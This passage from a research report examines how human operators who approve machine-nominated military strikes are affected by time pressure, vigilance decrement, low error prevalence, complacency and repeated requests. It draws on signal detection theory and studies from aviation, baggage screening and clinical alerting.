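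In the cases where bad advice had overturned a correct judgment, the final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, though with only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could well be due to chance. Reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, a statistically significant change. A yes-or-no count can miss this kind of growing influence because people can move closer to the machine's number without crossing the cutoff. Similarly, an operator's threshold can drift for some time before a particular invalid nomination gets through.

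The 7% also understates how often experts gave up a correct initial estimate when the AI's advice was wrong, because the denominator includes all assisted estimates, even those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start.

Accumulation models offer one explanation of how advice and time pressure might interact. In an air traffic control experiment that Boag and colleagues describe, an imperfect aid advised people on whether aircraft were in conflict. The advice slowed the accumulation of evidence for the opposing answer. People still had to process the evidence to reach either answer, so the aid did not simply trigger responses. This supports the view that people shift toward a machine's answer rather than defer to it on a fixed share of cases. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a model to examine the same distinction and found that,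 compared with working unaided, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

Rejecting a nominated target always means disagreeing with the machine. If a nomination makes operators slower to reject, a deadline will cut off more rejections than approvals. If the system lets these unfinished rejections lapse, no strike follows, but if the operator has to answer before the next nomination appears, some of them may become approvals.

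People may also stop gathering evidence early even without a deadline. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants gathered evidence step by step to identify a hostile ship. They took an average of 15.9 steps with an automated aid and 20.0 without one, and they were more accurate with the aid, so stopping sooner was sensible on average. But participants who took more steps tended to be more accurate, even among those with the aid (a correlation of 0.37).

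### Military tasks

Boussemart and colleagues studied strike planning rather than approval. Sixteen people, mostly students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions and could use an automated planner. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds that participants used the planner more often, but had no significant effect on performance. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Extreme time pressure, it seems, can also stop people from using a machine that would help them.

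Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, studied a task closer to approving nominations. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated recommendation about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The shorter limit made their decisions less accurate and raised their workload, and explaining the recommendations more fully did not cancel the effect.

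Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe that result as people catching fewer of the AI's errors, which in this report's terms is a rise in F. They expected a similar result among soldiers. At Belgium's Royal Military Academy, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators deciding whether to attack, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision and with or without AI advice. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others, and in the rest it would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure.

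In a study by Salatino and colleagues, participants attacked in 95.8% of the clearly justified scenarios, 1.8% of the clearly wrong ones and 60.3% of the morally difficult ones. They report no effect on attack rates other than that of scenario type. Time pressure did lower participants' ratings of how responsible they felt, from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and AI advice lowered them from 75.2 to 69.1.

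The null result for attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Treating attacks in the justified scenarios as hits and attacks in the wrong ones as wrong approvals gives a d′ of about 3.8. A d′ that high usually means people found the cases easy, so a deadline was unlikely to lower sensitivity much. Participants also reviewed the scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation, the order that protected people from time pressure in Rieger and Manzey's luggage task. The morally difficult scenarios were harder but had no correct answer, so they can show a change in willingness to attack but not in d′.

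*Split-Second Decisions*, a follow-up preprint, tested AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Cadets and officers followed wrong and morally questionable recommendations more often with AI assistance, but time pressure did not increase the effect. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that time pressure makes soldiers defer to a machine, and it deserves some weight because the participants were military and the decisions were about bombing.

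However, some of the wrong suggestions were obviously wrong, and a person can catch an obvious error in four seconds. The difficult scenarios were less clear-cut. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five expert officers judged each candidate scenario, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer chose to attack. The experts attacked only 20% of the time in those 15, so exactly one of the five chose to attack in each. The participants never learned that most of the experts had decided against attacking in every one, and a four-to-one vote is more a standard of judgment than a fact about the target.

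## Event rate, time on task and the vigilance decrement

A high request rate shortens each review from the start of a shift. Its effects may also grow as the shift goes on, because people who watch for rare events tend to catch fewer of them the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The event rate in such tasks is the number of items per minute that a person has to judge, critical or not. For someone reviewing nominations, it is the hourly request rate divided by 60.

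Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, trace vigilance research back to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a hand move round a plain clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decrement, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

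### What a conservative shift means for an approver

In vigilance research, the signal is the rare critical event, and "yes" means reporting it. When most nominations are valid, the critical event is an invalid nomination, which the operator reports by rejecting it. In vigilance terms, Operator A, who approves 95% of valid nominations and 30% of invalid ones, detects 70% of critical events and falsely reports 5% of ordinary items. A's d′ is still 2.17, but c changes from −0.56 to +0.56.

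Vigilance researchers call a shift "conservative" when people become less willing to report a critical event. An approver who makes the same shift rejects fewer nominations and approves more, both valid and invalid. To avoid confusion with H and F, "detection" below means correctly reporting a critical event, and "false report" means reporting an ordinary item as critical.

### The classic account

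The first researchers to apply signal detection theory to the decrement disagreed about its cause. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a more conservative criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate point out that people in Mackworth and Taylor's study responded about every five seconds, while those in Broadbent and Gregory's responded at most once a minute.

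In 1977, Parasuraman and Davies offered a way to reconcile such results. They classified vigilance tasks by several features and found that two mattered. These were the event rate and whether people had to compare each item with a standard held in memory (a "successive" task) or could see everything they needed on the display (a "simultaneous" task). Sensitivity fell over a watch only in successive tasks with a high event rate (at least one item every 2.5 seconds). At lower rates, the response criterion usually became more conservative instead.

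In 1979, Parasuraman had people monitor sounds played 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. In the simultaneous task, they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive task, every sound was a tone and they listened for a slightly louder one. Detections and false reports both declined in all four conditions, but d′ fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

By this rule, operators reviewing targets should lose little sensitivity over a shift. One item every 2.5 seconds is 1,440 an hour, eight times the rate for an operator who gets 180 nominations an hour. The memory condition probably does apply, since operators compare each image with rules and examples they remember. But reviewing a nomination takes far more work than judging a tone, so the number of items may understate the load. Utilisation, the share of time spent on reviews, may be a better basis for comparison.

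### How large the loss of sensitivity looked

See and colleagues challenged the narrow rule in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each of 138 conditions, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of the random variation in people's scores. The average effect was 0.71. The table regroups their breakdown, which Klein and Feltmate reproduce, with the number of conditions in brackets after each average effect. Sensory tasks involve physical changes such as brightness, while cognitive tasks use symbols such as digits.

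| Kind of task | Effect at low event rates | Effect at high event rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, successive | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Sensory, simultaneous | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Cognitive, successive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |
| Cognitive, simultaneous | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |

See and colleagues concluded that people do lose sensitivity over time in many kinds of task. In their regression, a faster event rate sharply increased the predicted loss for successive sensory tasks and simultaneous cognitive tasks, but slightly reduced it for simultaneous sensory tasks and successive cognitive tasks. Target review is probably closest to a successive cognitive task, but only eight of the conditions were of that type.

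An effect size is measured relative to how much scores varied, so a value of 0.71 does not mean that d′ fell by 0.71. Swets, reviewing the literature in the 1970s, put the statistically significant losses of d′ at about 20%. A loss of that size would reduce operator A's d′ from 2.17 to 1.74 and, if c stayed the same, raise A's wrong approval rate from 30% to 38%.

### The floor effect

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity could be an artefact. People in vigilance experiments often make almost no false reports. When they become more conservative, their detections fall but their false reports can barely fall further, so their calculated sensitivity drops even if their actual sensitivity has not changed.

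Suppose a watcher with a true d′ of 3.5 judges 100 ordinary items in each half of a watch. In the first half, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the average ordinary item. The watcher detects 84% of critical events and has a false report rate of 0.6%, so more often than not there are no false reports in 100 items. In the second half, the threshold rises to 3 and detections drop to 69%. An analyst who sees no false reports in either half, and applies the log-linear rule to that zero, will calculate a d′ of about 3.6 for the first half and 3.1 for the second. The analysis shows a loss of sensitivity, although only the threshold changed.

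The equivalent for an approver is hardly ever rejecting a valid nomination. Operator B, for example, approves 99% of valid nominations. If B became more lenient, F could rise a long way while H barely moved, and a short record could easily make it look as if B had lost the ability to tell valid nominations from invalid ones.

A′, the most common alternative to d′, does not solve the problem. Simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe show that A′ falls as bias moves away from neutral, even when true sensitivity stays constant. Researchers often use A′, which is based on the area under the ROC curve, because they regard it as free of assumptions about bell curves.

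Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included "lures", the names of creatures without four legs, which led to more false reports. When they analysed all the words together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more conservative. When they analysed only the targets and lures, the conservative shift remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

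Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected that the lures created three kinds of item instead of two, which calls for two thresholds and three separate measures of sensitivity. They also criticised the 12-minute, unsupervised online task. They argued that the neutral words, though left out of the analysis, were still in the task and could have drained the mental resources people needed to tell targets from lures. They added that near-zero false reports distort measures of bias as well as sensitivity, so a floor effect cannot rule out a real loss.

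The objection about neutral words seems weak. If those words had used up people's mental resources, people should have got worse at telling targets from lures, and they did not. The point about bias is correct, but it also weakens the older evidence for a loss of sensitivity in any study where false reports were close to zero. Resolving the dispute required a method that did not depend on just one detection rate and one false report rate.

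### Separating lost sensitivity, a shifted threshold and lapses

McCarley and Yamani proposed such a method in 2021. They added a third mechanism, the lapse, in which a person stops paying attention and answers without using the evidence. For an approver, a lapse could mean approving a nomination without examining it. The table shows three ways operator A's wrong approval rate could rise from 30% to 38% over a shift.

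| What changes | H | F | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of shift) | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Sensitivity falls by a fifth | 92% | 38% | 1.74 | −0.56 |
| Threshold becomes more lenient | 97% | 38% | 2.17 | −0.78 |
| A approves 11% of nominations unexamined | 96% | 38% | 2.01 | −0.70 |

Among 90 valid nominations, A would reject about seven after losing sensitivity, three after the threshold change and four with the lapses. Those counts are too close to distinguish reliably in a single shift, and in practice the three changes could occur together.

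McCarley and Yamani's solution was to vary the strength of the evidence and plot how often people report a critical event at each strength. The result is an S-shaped psychometric curve. As Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain, a shift in threshold moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses keep it from reaching 0% or 100%, because an inattentive person gets even the easiest items wrong. Their version of the model is

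P(report) = (1 − φ) · Φ((x − κ)/τ) + φ · π

Here x is the strength of the evidence, κ is the threshold, τ is the noise in the person's judgment, φ is the lapse rate and π is the chance of guessing "critical" during a lapse. Φ, the inverse of z, converts a distance in standard deviations into a proportion. Detection and false report rates provide only two numbers, too few to estimate four unknowns.

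The first study to use psychometric curves this way found lower sensitivity, a more conservative threshold and more lapses. The loss of sensitivity has since been hard to reproduce. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021) repeated the work online and found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a conservative shift and only anecdotal evidence for lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed most of the decrement to bias and lapses.

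The strongest test so far is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026). Its 356 participants judged whether the gap between two small shapes exceeded a set size, with shifting visual noise and a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, both chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The researchers found decisive evidence against such a loss, and for a conservative shift, more lapses and fewer guesses of "critical". They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported lower sensitivity, and they attributed that result to a badly specified model.

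A task closer to target review produced hardly any decrement. Gyles and colleagues asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers and to judge from four three-digit readings whether network activity was malicious. Readings averaged 510 for malicious activity and 490 for normal activity, but varied enough to overlap. The 180 participants included in the analysis had 1.5 seconds for each set of readings. Over 12 minutes, their detection and false report rates each fell by about one percentage point. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but people also became slightly more precise in judging the numbers, which partly hid the effect of the extra lapses.

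Before the 2026 study, Klein and Feltmate thought it unjustified to rule out sensitivity loss in all vigilance tasks. That still seems right, because nobody has repeated the whole range of older tasks with the newer methods. But the evidence now favours a shifted threshold and lapses as the main causes of the decrement. If so, an operator late in a shift may still be able to recognise an invalid nomination but be less ready to reject it, or may not be looking.

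### Why the threshold drifts

A conservative shift can be a reasonable adjustment. People often begin a watch expecting more critical events than occur, perhaps because events were frequent in training, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. According to Klein and Feltmate, Craig's reanalysis of 30 published studies strongly supports this explanation. If an approver starts out too suspicious, becoming more willing to approve might even bring their threshold closer to the best one.

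The adjustment can also overshoot. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis that people judge how common critical events are partly by how often they have reported them. A conservative watcher misses some events, concludes that they are rarer than they are, and becomes even more conservative. An operator who never learns which approvals were wrong would have little protection against this.

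Feedback seems to reduce the vigilance decrement. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, the standardised fall in d′ was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it, and the conservative shift was also smaller with feedback. The fall in d′ could partly reflect a floor effect, but the difference between the groups is still relevant to operators who rarely learn whether they were right.

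### Answering every item

In many vigilance tasks, people respond only when they detect something, so a lapse of attention is recorded the same way as a decision that nothing is there. An approver, however, must answer before a strike can go ahead, and one might expect this requirement to keep their attention on the task.

Two experiments from the same laboratory suggest that requiring an answer to every request would not prevent the threshold from shifting. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of images and responded only to those that stayed on the screen slightly longer. Their d′ fell and their criterion became more conservative. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people judged every image as short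 or long. Their d′ did not change significantly, but their criterion still became more conservative, by about 0.07 with each block of roughly five minutes. They also left more images unanswered as time went on, but this did not drive the shift.

The images also lasted longer in the second experiment, so the demand for an answer may not explain the steady d′. If operator A's threshold drifted toward approval at the same pace for half an hour, A's approvals of invalid nominations would rise from 30% to about 43%, while approvals of valid ones would rise only from 95% to 98%. The drift might well level off, so these figures are only an illustration.

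People who are required to answer can still do so without looking. Laboratory researchers can detect a lapse from a missing answer, but an operator working through a nomination queue can click "approve" during a lapse, and the record will show an ordinary approval.

### When errors have consequences

Laboratory participants lose little by missing a signal. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss Hancock's argument that the decrement arises largely from making people do an artificial monitoring task. They cite a study of mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal, that found no decline in sensitivity over time. But they also cite declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring, so high stakes do not reliably prevent a decrement.

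Airport baggage screening is a useful comparison because screeners must clear or reject every bag, dangerous items are rare and a miss could be disastrous. Sending a bag for a manual search corresponds to rejecting a nomination. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed 22 screeners at an international airport who worked for up to 60 minutes at a time instead of the usual 20. The screeners had at most 20 seconds for each image. The researchers measured detection using fictional threats that the system inserted into some images.

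Detection stayed stable over time at low and average workloads and fell only at high ones. The coefficient printed for this interaction has the opposite sign, probably because of a misprint, since the rest of the article describes a fall under high load. Screeners also sent fewer bags for manual search and made decisions faster as a session went on. Buser and colleagues suggest that screeners sped up to save effort. An operator who did the same would approve more nominations and lose sensitivity by looking at each one for less time, even if the queue had not grown.

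The study has two limitations for this purpose. Screeners could stop early if they felt tired, so the longest sessions may overrepresent people who still felt fresh. The researchers also measured workload as the number of images screened per minute, which depends partly on the screener's chosen pace.

An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern. Buser and colleagues report that detection in that study stayed stable at low event rates, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. For an approver, that would mean F rising from 6% to 13%. A rate of 5.4 a minute is 324 an hour, or one image about every 11 seconds. The classic threshold of 24 a minute is far higher, so it is a poor guide to safe request rates for complex images.

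The field studies suggest that trained people doing consequential work can maintain detection for half an hour or more if the load is moderate, but they can't show which feature of the work is responsible. Screeners got immediate feedback on the fictional threats, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that people also do better when they control the pace. Operators facing a backlog could have neither feedback nor control of the pace. The machine's filter may also increase the decrement by removing the most obvious invalid objects, since the decrement tends to be larger when critical events are hard to notice.

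### Bursts and quiet spells

Nominations probably arrive in bursts, a pattern none of these experiments tested. The closest evidence comes from *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks*, in which people became more conservative over time but were readier to report critical events when items arrived at irregular intervals than at regular ones. An approver who reacted the same way would reject more nominations in an irregular queue.

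A burst is a more severe change than an irregular interval because the event rate jumps. Quiet spells could provide rest, and the arrival of a batch could restore attention as Mackworth's telephone call did. Or the operator's mind could wander during a quiet spell, just before the nominations that leave the least time to recover. The airport data cannot show which happens, because Buser and colleagues averaged the workload from the start of each session. By that measure, a screener who saw 60 images spread evenly over half an hour would have the same workload as one who saw all 60 in the last ten minutes.

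## Why rare errors and repeated approvals favour saying yes

An operator who expects almost every nomination to be valid can lean toward approval from the start of a shift. Most of the evidence on such expectations comes from visual search tasks, in which people say whether a target object is present among others. The rarer the target, the more often they miss it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

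### The prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background, and varied the share of images that contained a tool. For an operator checking nominations for faults, a tool is like an invalid nomination, and missing one is like a wrong approval. The last column of the table shows how many misses each rate would produce in 1,000 images.

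| Images with a tool | Tools missed | Misses per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

In a 2010 study, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert varied the share of bags containing a weapon over 1,000 trials of a simulated baggage search. As weapons became rarer, people needed more evidence before calling an item a weapon and gave up sooner on bags where they had found nothing, but their sensitivity did not change. When 98% of bags held a weapon, people raised more false alarms and took much longer to declare a bag clear, but they were no quicker to report a weapon.

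Which result applies to target approval depends on what the operator is looking for. An operator who looks for reasons to reject will require a more obvious fault as faults become rare, and will stop looking sooner. An operator who looks for proof that the target is valid is like the searchers at 98%, and will accept weaker proof. F rises in both cases, but only the first operator tends to approve faster.

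Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between rare targets (present on 1–30% of trials) and common ones (40–60%). When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations toward saying that the target was absent. Sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices, and time limits made no detectable difference. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished, so 1.80 is probably somewhat too high.

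The shift also grew with the gap in prevalence, by about 0.05 for each percentage point. By that estimate, a drop in invalid nominations from 10% to 2% would add roughly 0.4 to the shift.

Checking identity documents is closer to target approval, because the usual answer is "yes, this matches". *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, found that as mismatches become rarer, people use less information to declare a match and make more of their errors with high confidence. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fakes.

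Some kinds of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An operator who often sees out-of-date locations might keep catching them but miss the one ambulance in a thousand nominations.

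A changed criterion may not explain every miss. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses came from answering too fast, and that people caught them when they could correct their last response. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that a chance to correct did not restore performance in a more complex baggage search. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed misses to drifting attention instead. These explanations call for different remedies, since an undo button would help someone who answered too fast but not someone who never noticed the problem.

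### When a better machine still means fewer wrong approvals

Suppose a nominating system improves, and the share of invalid nominations falls from 10% to 2%. The operator comes to trust it more, and F, the probability of approving an invalid nomination, rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Of every 1,000 nominations, the operator used to approve 30 invalid ones (0.3 × 100) and now approves 14 (0.7 × 20). The people near the targets are safer, although the operator now rejects only 6 invalid nominations instead of 70.

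Wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations fall whenever invalid nominations shrink by a larger factor than F grows. Here invalid nominations fell fivefold and F rose by a factor of 2.3, so wrong approvals fell. If the machine had cut invalid nominations only to 5%, wrong approvals would have risen once F passed 0.6. With a starting F of 0.3, cutting invalid nominations to below 3% guarantees fewer wrong approvals, because F can't exceed 1.

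That guarantee holds only for a fixed number of nominations. A more accurate system will probably get more use, and if the number of nominations grows more than 2.14-fold, a rate of 14 wrong approvals per 1,000 produces more wrong approvals in total than the original 30 per 1,000 did. A commander who doubles the request rate because the machine has become more accurate will get 28 wrong approvals for every 30 before, which removes almost all of the gain in safety.

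Even an operator who adjusts the approval threshold perfectly can make more wrong approvals when a smaller share of nominations is invalid. For example, an operator might have operator A's sensitivity and share A's implied judgement that a wrong approval is 2.7 times as bad as a missed target. The best threshold for this operator is strict when half of all nominations are invalid and looser when only 20% are, and wrong approvals rise from 31 to 37 per 1,000 nominations. Approvals of valid targets nearly double, from 368 to 718, so the change is good by A's own values, though people living near the targets might disagree.

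### When rarity makes people more suspicious

Rarity can also have the opposite effect and lead people to widen a category. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then started saying yes to purplish dots they had earlier rejected. The same happened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to stay consistent.

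In one of the seven studies, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If operators behaved the same way, a better machine would make them stricter, and F would fall.

Which of the two effects occurs seems to depend on whether people get feedback on their performance. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, gave the same people the dot task with and without feedback after each answer and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, as the prevalence effect predicts, and more when they didn't. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

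Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave consistently, but that what they monitor depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people can see only their own answers. They notice that they hardly ever say "blue" any more, wonder whether they have become too strict, and start saying it more readily. People who get feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more reluctant to say "blue".

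Operators who approve strikes rarely find out whether they were right, so at first they seem to belong with the people who became more suspicious. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that ID checkers also lack feedback on their decisions, because if anyone knew the truth in time to provide it, no human checker would be needed. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every trial, and they warn that laboratory work may overstate the effect in jobs without such feedback.

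People can know that errors are rare even when they get no feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested medical professionals and novices on images of blood cells, some of them a sign of leukaemia. The participants did not know in advance how common the abnormal cells were. Both groups became reluctant to report abnormal cells when these were rare and feedback was available, though the effect was smaller for the professionals. Neither group shifted much without feedback. In earlier studies that the paper reviews, however, people who knew the base rate showed the prevalence effect without feedback.

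This account is probably the best guide to target approval. An operator whose commander says the system is right 98% of the time has been given the base rate and should drift toward approving. The drift depends on the stated figure, so it would be just as strong if the true figure were 80%. An operator who knows nothing about the system's accuracy may hardly drift at all, or may grow more suspicious. This account does not easily explain why the people whom Levari and colleagues warned about the coming decline still widened their category. Perhaps people need to know the actual rate, not just the direction of the change.

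A bias learned in training can also carry over. In both the dot task and *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who had just completed a block with rare targets and feedback were still reluctant to report targets in a following block without feedback. An operator who trains on a realistic queue, with few invalid nominations and a score after each answer, may therefore start the job already inclined to approve.

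Skewed feedback could also favour approval. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers exaggerated how often people missed rare items, which made people readier to report them. In target approval, the rare items are wrong nominations, and operators could easily become less ready to flag them if they hear complaints about rejected valid targets but never learn of wrong approvals.

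Higher stakes only partly protect against missing rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for finding rare targets helped people find them, but when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. This agrees with earlier evidence that people adjust their thresholds more for frequencies than for consequences.

### Complacency and learned trust

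Automation researchers describe a related problem, complacency, in which people check a machine too little because they assume it is working. In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it.

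*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports the classic experiment. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. People were much worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant.

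The experiment compared machines of constant reliability with machines whose reliability changed, and some of the constant machines were unreliable. The result therefore shows that people stopped checking machines that performed predictably, although writers often cite it as proof that people monitor reliable machines badly. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught failures efficiently whatever the machine's reliability. An operator who only reviews nominations may thus be less prone to complacency than one who also handles radio traffic and weapon assignments.

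Parasuraman and Manzey also describe how complacency can reinforce itself. Each time an operator skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping seems safer. If the machine is rarely wrong, this can continue for a long time. For example, if 2% of nominations were invalid and operators learned of only one in ten of their wrong approvals, an operator who approved everything unread would get through an average of 500 nominations before learning of a mistake.

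Much of what looks like complacency may be sensible. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people were more likely to accept alarms without checking them when a larger share of the alarms was valid. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people looked for threats with an automated aid while also doing a tracking task, and their behaviour moved toward the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best. In a later study, participants gave up some accuracy on the threats to do better at tracking, which is reasonable if both tasks count. Participants in both studies learned after each trial how the machine had done, so the experiments offer little evidence about whether people would find the right balance without that information.

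### Alerts in the clinic

Hospitals and clinics provide field evidence on how people respond to repeated machine requests for a decision. Clinicians override a large share of the alerts their record systems send about risky prescriptions and overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations: clinicians might have too much to process, or they might grow numb to an alert after seeing it many times.

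The results fit the first explanation better, although the total amount of work made no difference. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance of newly introduced reminders should have declined over time, but it did not. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to be sicker, so clinicians may sometimes have had good reasons to set the reminders aside.

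In a clinic, dismissing the machine is the easy answer because the doctor has already chosen a drug, and overriding the alert lets the prescription go ahead. Ignoring alerts is also usually harmless, since many are uninformative. Similarly, in airport screening, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that operators who experience many false alarms start to ignore the machine, the "cry wolf" effect. A nominating system with a high validity rate reverses the situation, because agreeing with it is usually right. The clinical data suggest that crowding several requests into one decision matters more than a long day, which is relevant when nominations arrive in batches, but they can't show that tired operators approve strikes.

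Repeated requests could be worse for target approval than for clinics. Suppose the system renominates an invalid target each time an operator rejects it, and operator A judges it afresh each time. A approves 30% of invalid nominations at the first attempt, so the chance that A approves this one within three attempts is 66%. The chance would be lower if A remembered the earlier rejection or saw the same flaw each time, but it could be close to 66% if a different reviewer judged the target each time and reviewers tended to make different mistakes.

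### Reasonable trust or habit

F can rise after the machine improves even if the operator is still judging each nomination carefully. If operator A keeps the same sensitivity and weights errors the same way while invalid nominations fall from 10% to 2%, A's best F rises from 30% to 60%. So most of the rise to 70% in the earlier example could be a correct response to a better machine. An F of 60% may still be unacceptable. If a wrong approval counted as much as 20 missed targets, the best F would rise only from 7% to 25%.

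Once approval becomes habitual, it no longer depends on the evidence. *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013) reports similar behaviour in people searching for targets on a screen. Participants could click on a target, or press a "present" button if they hadn't seen one but thought it was there. They used the button more when the search was hard and when targets were common. Guessing "present" is a good policy when targets are common, but a similar pattern of guessing appeared in an experiment with no targets at all.

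Two operators both wrongly approve 60% of invalid nominations when 98% of nominations are valid. The first has A's sensitivity and has lowered the threshold by exactly the right amount. The second approves 43% of nominations unread and judges the rest as A did when 10% were invalid. In the "blatantly invalid" row, the average evidence is two standard deviations weaker than for an ordinary invalid nomination, as might be the case for a clearly marked ambulance.

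| Share approved | Lowers the threshold | Approves 43% unread |
|---|---|---|
| Valid nominations | 99% | 97% |
| Ordinary invalid nominations | 60% | 60% |
| Blatantly invalid nominations | 4% | 43% |
| Ordinary invalid nominations, once validity falls back to 90% | 30% | 60% |

An investigator who relied on the overall approval rate would suspect the wrong person, since the first operator approves 98.5% of all nominations and the second 96.4%. Their decisions on blatant cases distinguish them far better, but combat may produce very few such cases, so a commander would need to insert known ones into the queue to get a usable number.

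The last row suggests another test, which is to change the machine's threshold, tell the operators, and see whether they become stricter. Researchers could also vary the stakes. Operators who weigh the consequences should approve fewer doubtful strikes on apartment blocks than on parked trucks, while operators who approve requests without reading them will approve both equally often.

Review times and records of which images the operator opened can show that the operator did not review a nomination, but skipping the review can be reasonable when another task needs attention or the request rate is very high. Before calling the skipping a habit, an investigator would want to see it continue during a quiet period when the machine is known to have become less accurate.

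## Experiments on people who approve or reject machine-recommended strikes

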